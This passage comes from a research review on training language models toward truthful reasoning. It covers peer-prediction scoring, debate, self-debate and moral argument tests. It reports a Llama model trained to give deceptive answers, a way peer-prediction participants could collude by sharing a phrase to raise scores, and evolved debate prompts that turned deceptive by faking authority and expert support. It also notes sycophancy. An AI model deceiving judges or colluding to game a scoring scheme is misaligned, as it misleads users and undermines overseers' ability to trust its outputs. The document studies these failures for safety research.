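If its answer raises the expert's estimate of what the first participant said from 50 to 80 per cent, it scores about 0.47. It scores zero if the estimate doesn't change, and about −0.92 if the estimate falls to 20 per cent. The expert never has to decide which answer is right. When everyone starts from the same assumptions about how answers are related, honest reporting is an equilibrium, and no other equilibrium gives anyone a higher score. Qiu and colleagues prove an approximate version of this result for participants with different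 assumptions, provided there are enough participants and experts.

To test the method, they trained a Llama model with 8 billion weights to give deceptive answers. They then collected answers from four copies of Llama, one of which had instructions to deceive, and trained the deceptive model to prefer answers with high peer-prediction scores. This second round of training restored most of the accuracy the model had lost. The expert had 135 million weights, but its scores worked better as a training signal than the verdicts of a judge about 50 times its size. In separate tests, model judges did worse than guessing at spotting deceptive models 5 to 20 times their size, while peer prediction still worked when the size gap was more than 100 times.

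The training mostly brought back answers the model already knew, and it made little difference to models that hadn't learned to deceive. Honest participants can also share a mistake. If they all believe that the ball in the bat-and-ball puzzle costs 10 cents, then "10 cents" is the best guide to what the others will say. Qiu and colleagues reply that somebody who has solved a tricky problem can often guess where others will go wrong, so a right answer with a full explanation may still help the expert predict the others' wrong answers.

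Collusion is harder to rule out. The theorems show that no participant gains by deceiving alone, but participants who change their behavior together might gain. If they all opened their answers with the same unusual phrase, reading one answer would make the others easier to predict, and everyone's score would rise whether or not the answers were true. The risk is greater in self-play, where every copy changes at once. Qiu and colleagues trained on a fixed collection of answers, so their participants could not learn to collude this way.

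## Whether the skill carries over to new tasks

Most of the experiments so far tested models on the kind of task they had trained on. Developers usually also want reasoning that finds the truth on subjects for which they had no reward to give. Such reasoning needs to be abstract, meaning that the same steps work whatever the subject. For example, looking for a case that would make a claim false helps with a card puzzle, a proof or a contract, whereas knowing that a certain judge likes long answers helps only with similar judges.

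A model's skill at arguing can carry over to new tasks without making its answers more accurate. After Zhou's model had trained on its own verdicts, its wrong answers also convinced judges that had played no part in the training. Tests on new tasks therefore have to show that the model's accuracy improves, as well as that it still argues well.

### Reasoning that reads like a conversation

Some models trained with verifiable rewards write reasoning that reads as if several people were discussing the problem. In *Reasoning Models Generate Societies of Thought*, Kim, Lai and colleagues (2026) studied how common this is and whether it helps. They gave 8,262 problems to two reasoning models, DeepSeek-R1 and QwQ-32B, and to four models trained to follow instructions but not to reason at length. They then used Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro to check each solution for four behaviours: asking and answering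 a question, shifting perspective, expressing a conflict between perspectives ("Wait, that can't be right"), and reconciling the two sides.

Kim and colleagues compared each reasoning model with an instruction-following model built from the same base, controlling for solution length. R1's solutions were 35 percentage points more likely than its counterpart's to contain questions and answers, and 21 points more likely to contain a shift of perspective. For QwQ-32B, the differences were 46 and 38 points, and its solutions were also 29 points more likely to contain conflicts between perspectives. But the models in each pair differed in all their training after the base stage, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of the reward.

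In a smaller experiment, Kim and colleagues trained a base model with 3 billion weights on Countdown, an arithmetic game where the player combines given numbers to reach a target. For example, 25, 30, 3 and 4 make 32 as (30 − 25 + 3) × 4. Ninety per cent of the reward depended on the answer and ten per cent on the format. None of it depended on whether the reasoning sounded like a conversation. Over 250 training steps, accuracy rose from near zero to about 58 per cent, and self-questioning and conflicts between perspectives became more common. Shifts of perspective increased until about step 160 and then declined, while reconciliation hardly increased.

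To test whether such behaviour improves accuracy, the researchers altered the internal activity of an 8-billion-parameter Llama model derived from R1. They used a sparse autoencoder, a separate network that breaks down a model's internal activity into thousands of features, few of which are active at once. They picked a feature that becomes active on words like "Oh!" in conversation and strengthened it at every token while the model played Countdown. Accuracy rose from 27.1 to 54.8 per cent, and pushing the feature in the opposite direction lowered accuracy to 23.8 per cent.

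Most of that gain seems specific to this feature. Strengthening a randomly chosen conversational feature raised accuracy only about 4 points more than strengthening a randomly chosen feature of another kind. Strengthening the "Oh!" feature also made the model check its results nearly six more times per solution. A Countdown player can check any attempt by doing the arithmetic, and one who keeps trying will often succeed. Expressing surprise may therefore help because it starts another attempt, whether or not it brings in another point of view.

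Such features may also respond to particular words rather than to reasoning. Ma, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?*, examined features that were more active on reasoning than on other text. Between 45 and 90 per cent of them, depending on the model and data, also responded when the researchers inserted a few words typical of reasoning into text that contained no reasoning. Strengthening three such features in a Gemma model didn't improve its accuracy. The researchers didn't test the "Oh!" feature, and their results don't contradict its effect on Countdown, but they make it harder to infer from that effect that the model was consulting different perspectives.

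Before RL, Kim and colleagues also trained base models on 500 worked solutions, written as either dialogues or monologues about the same problems. After 40 steps of RL, the Qwen model trained on dialogues got about 38 per cent right, and the one trained on monologues got 28 per cent. For a Llama model of similar size, the figures at step 150 were 40 and 18 per cent. The dialogue format helped these models learn the game, although a Qwen model without this prior training eventually caught up.

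In the only part of the study that involved a different subject, models prepared with Countdown dialogues learned to tell true political headlines from made-up ones faster than unprepared models did. Since the comparison was with unprepared models, practice with monologues might have helped as much. The models also earned rewards for accuracy on the headlines, so the result doesn't show that the skill carries over to a new task without further training.

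### How far it resembles a group

Kim and colleagues see a parallel between the voices in a model's reasoning and human groups, citing Mercier and Sperber in support. But members of a human group can start with different answers, while the model's voices all come from the same weights and are likely to share blind spots. In Pecher's experiments, groups of four identical models didn't improve by debating.

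If the internal debate worked like a group discussion, we would expect it to overturn many wrong answers. Kang, Deng and colleagues (2025), in *First Try Matters*, tested this on eight reasoning models, including a version of R1, using five sets of mathematics problems. They found each point where a model reached a possible answer and checked what followed. More than 90 per cent of the further reasoning left the answer unchanged, and usually less than 2 per cent turned a wrong answer into a right one. Accuracy rose by only 1.4 to 3.5 points between the first answer and the last, compared with 41 points in Trouche and colleagues' discussion groups.

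The comparison is a little unfair to the models, because many of their first answers were right and needed no correction. Kang and colleagues also measured only what came after the first complete answer, and a useful conflict of perspectives could come earlier. When they trained other models on solutions containing more reflection, accuracy rose by about 4 points, nearly all because the first answers improved. So training on reflective text may help even though the reflections rarely correct anything.

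d'Aliberti and Ribeiro (2026), in *The Illusion of Insight in Reasoning Models*, analysed more than a million solutions and found that changes of approach partway through were rare, didn't become more frequent with training and seldom improved accuracy. That is hard to square with the rise in conflicts that Kim and colleagues observed, though the two studies may have counted different things. However, deliberately triggering a change of approach when a model was very uncertain did improve accuracy. This agrees with the "Oh!" experiment, and it requires only that a model reconsider at the right moment.

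The evidence for distinct voices is weaker still. Gemini divided each solution among imagined speakers and filled in a personality questionnaire for each one. On transcripts of human debates with the names removed, its estimates of the number of speakers correlated strongly (0.86) with the real numbers. But every debate had at least two speakers, so the check doesn't show whether Gemini would also find several speakers in one person's notes. The trained model's use of "we", which Kim and colleagues treat as a sign that its personas recognised themselves as a group, is also weak evidence, because mathematicians writing alone use "we" too.

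### What human text contributes

A simpler explanation is that the base model had already read many conversations, and RL made that way of writing more frequent. Several experiments support the general idea. *Echo Chamber* (2025) reports that when small models were trained from scratch on known mixtures of mathematical text and worked questions, RL then amplified one of the styles in the mixture and suppressed the others. In *Select and Improve* (2026), RL taught models to match each type of problem with the best of the methods they already knew. When one type of problem dominated the training set, the method that suited it came to dominate the models' reasoning. The paper suggests that this may explain earlier reports that RL increased backtracking and "aha moments".

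According to *Primitives and Paths* (2026), models trained with RL do better than their base models when each gets a few attempts at a problem, but the base models often catch up when both get many. Suppose a base model solves a problem 2 per cent of the time and RL raises this to 60 per cent. In 200 attempts, the base model has about a 98 per cent chance of solving the problem at least once, so RL has made an existing ability reliable. Other researchers report qualitatively new behaviour after RL, and *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* (2026) presents the question as unresolved.

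A base model can write in many styles, and rewarding accuracy made dialogue more common on Countdown, even if the dialogue originally came from human text. The style was therefore useful for the task, or at least accompanied something that was. This provides little independent support for the argumentative theory, because the models learned from people who had been arguing with one another for thousands of years. A more decisive test would apply the same RL to base models trained on little or no dialogue and see whether dialogue still appeared.

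Abilities that RL amplifies can still carry over to new tasks to some extent. In *Echo Chamber*, models trained with RL on school mathematics also improved on competition problems, though less on the hardest set, from AIME. All of these problems have answer keys, and the models had already been trained on many kinds of mathematics before RL began.

### Selecting arguments for persuasion

Some researchers think pressure to persuade produces more general reasoning than pressure to be right. A model rewarded for right answers may memorise whatever works on the training questions, while one that has to convince a sceptic must give reasons. *Optimizing for Persuasion Improves LLM Generalization* (Reedi, Gaven and colleagues, 2025) compared the two pressures in debates about stories the judge hadn't read.

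The researchers selected prompts and left the weights of their Qwen2.5 models unchanged. They began with 35 short instructions, such as "You use logical deduction to win debates" and "You lie", grouped into seven families, and gave each debater one instruction. In the persuasion version, an instruction's rating depended on how often it won. In the truth version, instructions worked in pairs, and a pair's rating depended on how often the judge reached the right answer. After each tournament, the researchers discarded the lower-rated half of each family and had a model write variations on the rest. As a control, they kept the worst instructions in one deliberately inept family. They repeated this for 20 generations and tested the 15 best on new questions.

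Their main measure was accuracy on the training questions minus accuracy on new ones, shown here in percentage points. A negative figure means the instructions led to higher accuracy on the new questions.

| Model size | Training questions | Selected for persuasion | Selected for truth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 billion weights | 3 | −2.3 | 11.7 |
| 7 billion weights | 100 | −0.4 | 0.2 |
| 32 billion weights | 3 | 1.5 | 3.3 |
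| 32 billion weights | 100 | −0.3 | −1.9 |
| 72 billion weights | 3 | −7.1 | 2.6 |
| 72 billion weights | 100 | −0.4 | 2.8 |

The headline result, a gap 13.94 points smaller for persuasion, comes from the smallest model and only three training questions. Luck alone could produce a difference like that. Suppose 35 instructions are equally good, and each gives the judge a 70 per cent chance of being right on any question. With about 12 of them, the judge will get all three training questions right. If we keep those 12, accuracy will be 100 per cent in training and about 70 per cent on new questions. If we instead keep the instructions that won the most debates, accuracy will be about 70 per cent on both, because we didn't use the right answers to choose them. The gap is much smaller with the second method even though the instructions it selects are no better.

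With 100 questions, luck matters less, and the difference between the two methods was much smaller and, for the middle-sized model, favoured truth. Reedi and colleagues also report that instructions selected for persuasion were often at least as accurate on new questions as those selected for truth, which is better evidence for their view than the gap. Google DeepMind's debate researchers found a smaller gap between training and test reward under a judge, so the pattern isn't confined to evolved prompts.

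The transfer was also fairly narrow. The new questions concerned different stories, but the format, the kind of judge and the hidden text were the same. Accuracy meant how often the judge was right when two debaters using the same instruction argued opposite sides, so the experiment measured how much the debates helped a judge, not whether a debater became better at working out the answer itself.

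In one run with the smallest model and 100 questions, instructions based on rational argument led for most of the 20 generations, but those based on deception overtook them in the last two. By then the deceptive instructions told debaters to present themselves as leading authorities and claim overwhelming support from experts. Reedi and colleagues conclude that developers shouldn't select for persuasion alone.

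### Rewarding the right response to a rival

In the argumentative theory, listeners keep speakers honest by judging their reasons well. Developers can train this judgment directly. In *Learning from Self-Debate*, Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026) had a model write eight solutions to a mathematics problem, then selected two of them. The more successful version used one solution with the most common answer and one with the second most common. The model read one as its own earlier answer and the other as a rival's, then answered again. An answer key determined the reward for both the first and the revised answers.

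A model gets less reward if it gives up a right answer or keeps a wrong one, and it can't get more by persuading others. The training therefore rewards the bias towards right answers that Choi and colleagues' model of debate lacked.

Five copies of Qwen3-8B voted on answers to four sets of mathematics problems before and after a round of debate. For models that had practised responding to rivals during training, debate raised the vote's average accuracy from 56.7 to 61.6 per cent. For models trained by ordinary RL with verifiable rewards, it lowered accuracy slightly, from 54.2 to 53.6 per cent. Training models to respond to rivals used more computation, but in a test on a smaller model it still did better after a shorter training run.

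Liu and colleagues also tested the mathematics-trained models on common-sense questions, sentence completion, professional medicine and people's preferences between answers. The new models averaged 73.8 per cent accuracy after debate, against 70.7 per cent for those trained with ordinary RL. Two-thirds of this improvement came from the preference task. Debate added only 0.2 points to the new models' accuracy, down from 5 in mathematics, so most of the improvement was in their direct answers. Debate lowered the ordinary RL models' accuracy by 1.2 points. The skill seems to have carried over mainly by making the new models less likely to switch answers for bad reasons.

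### Where there is no answer key

These tests of transfer still had a correct or preferred answer for each question. Liu and colleagues also had models summarise news articles, a task with no such answer. The score depended on how many words a summary shared with a reference version, which is a crude measure of quality. Before any debate, training with rival solutions made almost no difference to the score (36.0 against 35.8). Debate lowered the scores of models trained with and without rival solutions.

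In *Consistency Is Not Validity*, De Kuthy Meurers, Parisi and Bohnet (2026) tested whether learning to argue well about moral questions improves moral judgement. They took 156 dilemmas from four classic novels and used a logic program to check that nobody could fulfil both conflicting duties. A version of Google's Gemma 4 with about 4 billion weights wrote eight arguments about each dilemma from each of five assigned ethical standpoints, such as utilitarianism. The same model then compared the arguments in pairs, and those it judged better earned more reward.

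The model judged arguments written by people reasonably well. Excluding pairs where its verdict was a tie or depended on the order of the arguments, its verdicts matched those of human raters 93 per cent of the time when the raters had a strong preference and 55 per cent when they had a weak one. Training mainly taught the model a manner of speaking, with much more use of "must" and "should" and less of "because" and "though". De Kuthy Meurers and colleagues then gave it moral tests that it hadn't trained on.

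| Test | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Verdict on an ambiguous dilemma changes when the options swap places | 14.3% | 6.6% |
| Sides with whoever is telling the story | 45.3% | 44.0% |
| Accepts the user's framing of a problem | 5.2% | 7.5% |
| Picks the right moral for a fable | 56.5% | 53.4% |

The model became more decisive, and its answers depended less on the order of the options. But it was as sycophantic as before, tending to agree with the user, and slanted descriptions swayed it slightly more. The researchers suggest that a model rewarded for firm verdicts will take its premises from wherever they are easiest to find, usually the user's own account.

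Tests like these can reveal a fault even when nobody knows the right answer. If a model sides with a husband when he describes a quarrel and with his wife when she describes the same quarrel, it can't be right both times. Passing such a test proves much less, because a model that always sided with the older person would also pass. Only the fables test had clearly right answers, though its answer key allowed just one moral per fable.

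Training didn't make the model more consistent on every task. When it compared arguments written by people, its preference changed with the order of the arguments in 38.5 per cent of cases after training, up from 29.9 per cent before. Training also wasn't necessary for decisiveness. Four suitable examples reduced the untrained model's order-dependent verdicts to 2.1 per cent and made it less likely to side with the narrator, but it then accepted the user's framing 29 per cent of the time.

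De Kuthy Meurers and colleagues trained one small model, once in each version of the experiment, although two variations on the method produced the same pattern. They rewarded the model for how well it argued from its assigned standpoint, not for choosing the better course of action. The model also had no opponent with a reason to attack a premise that the judge had overlooked.
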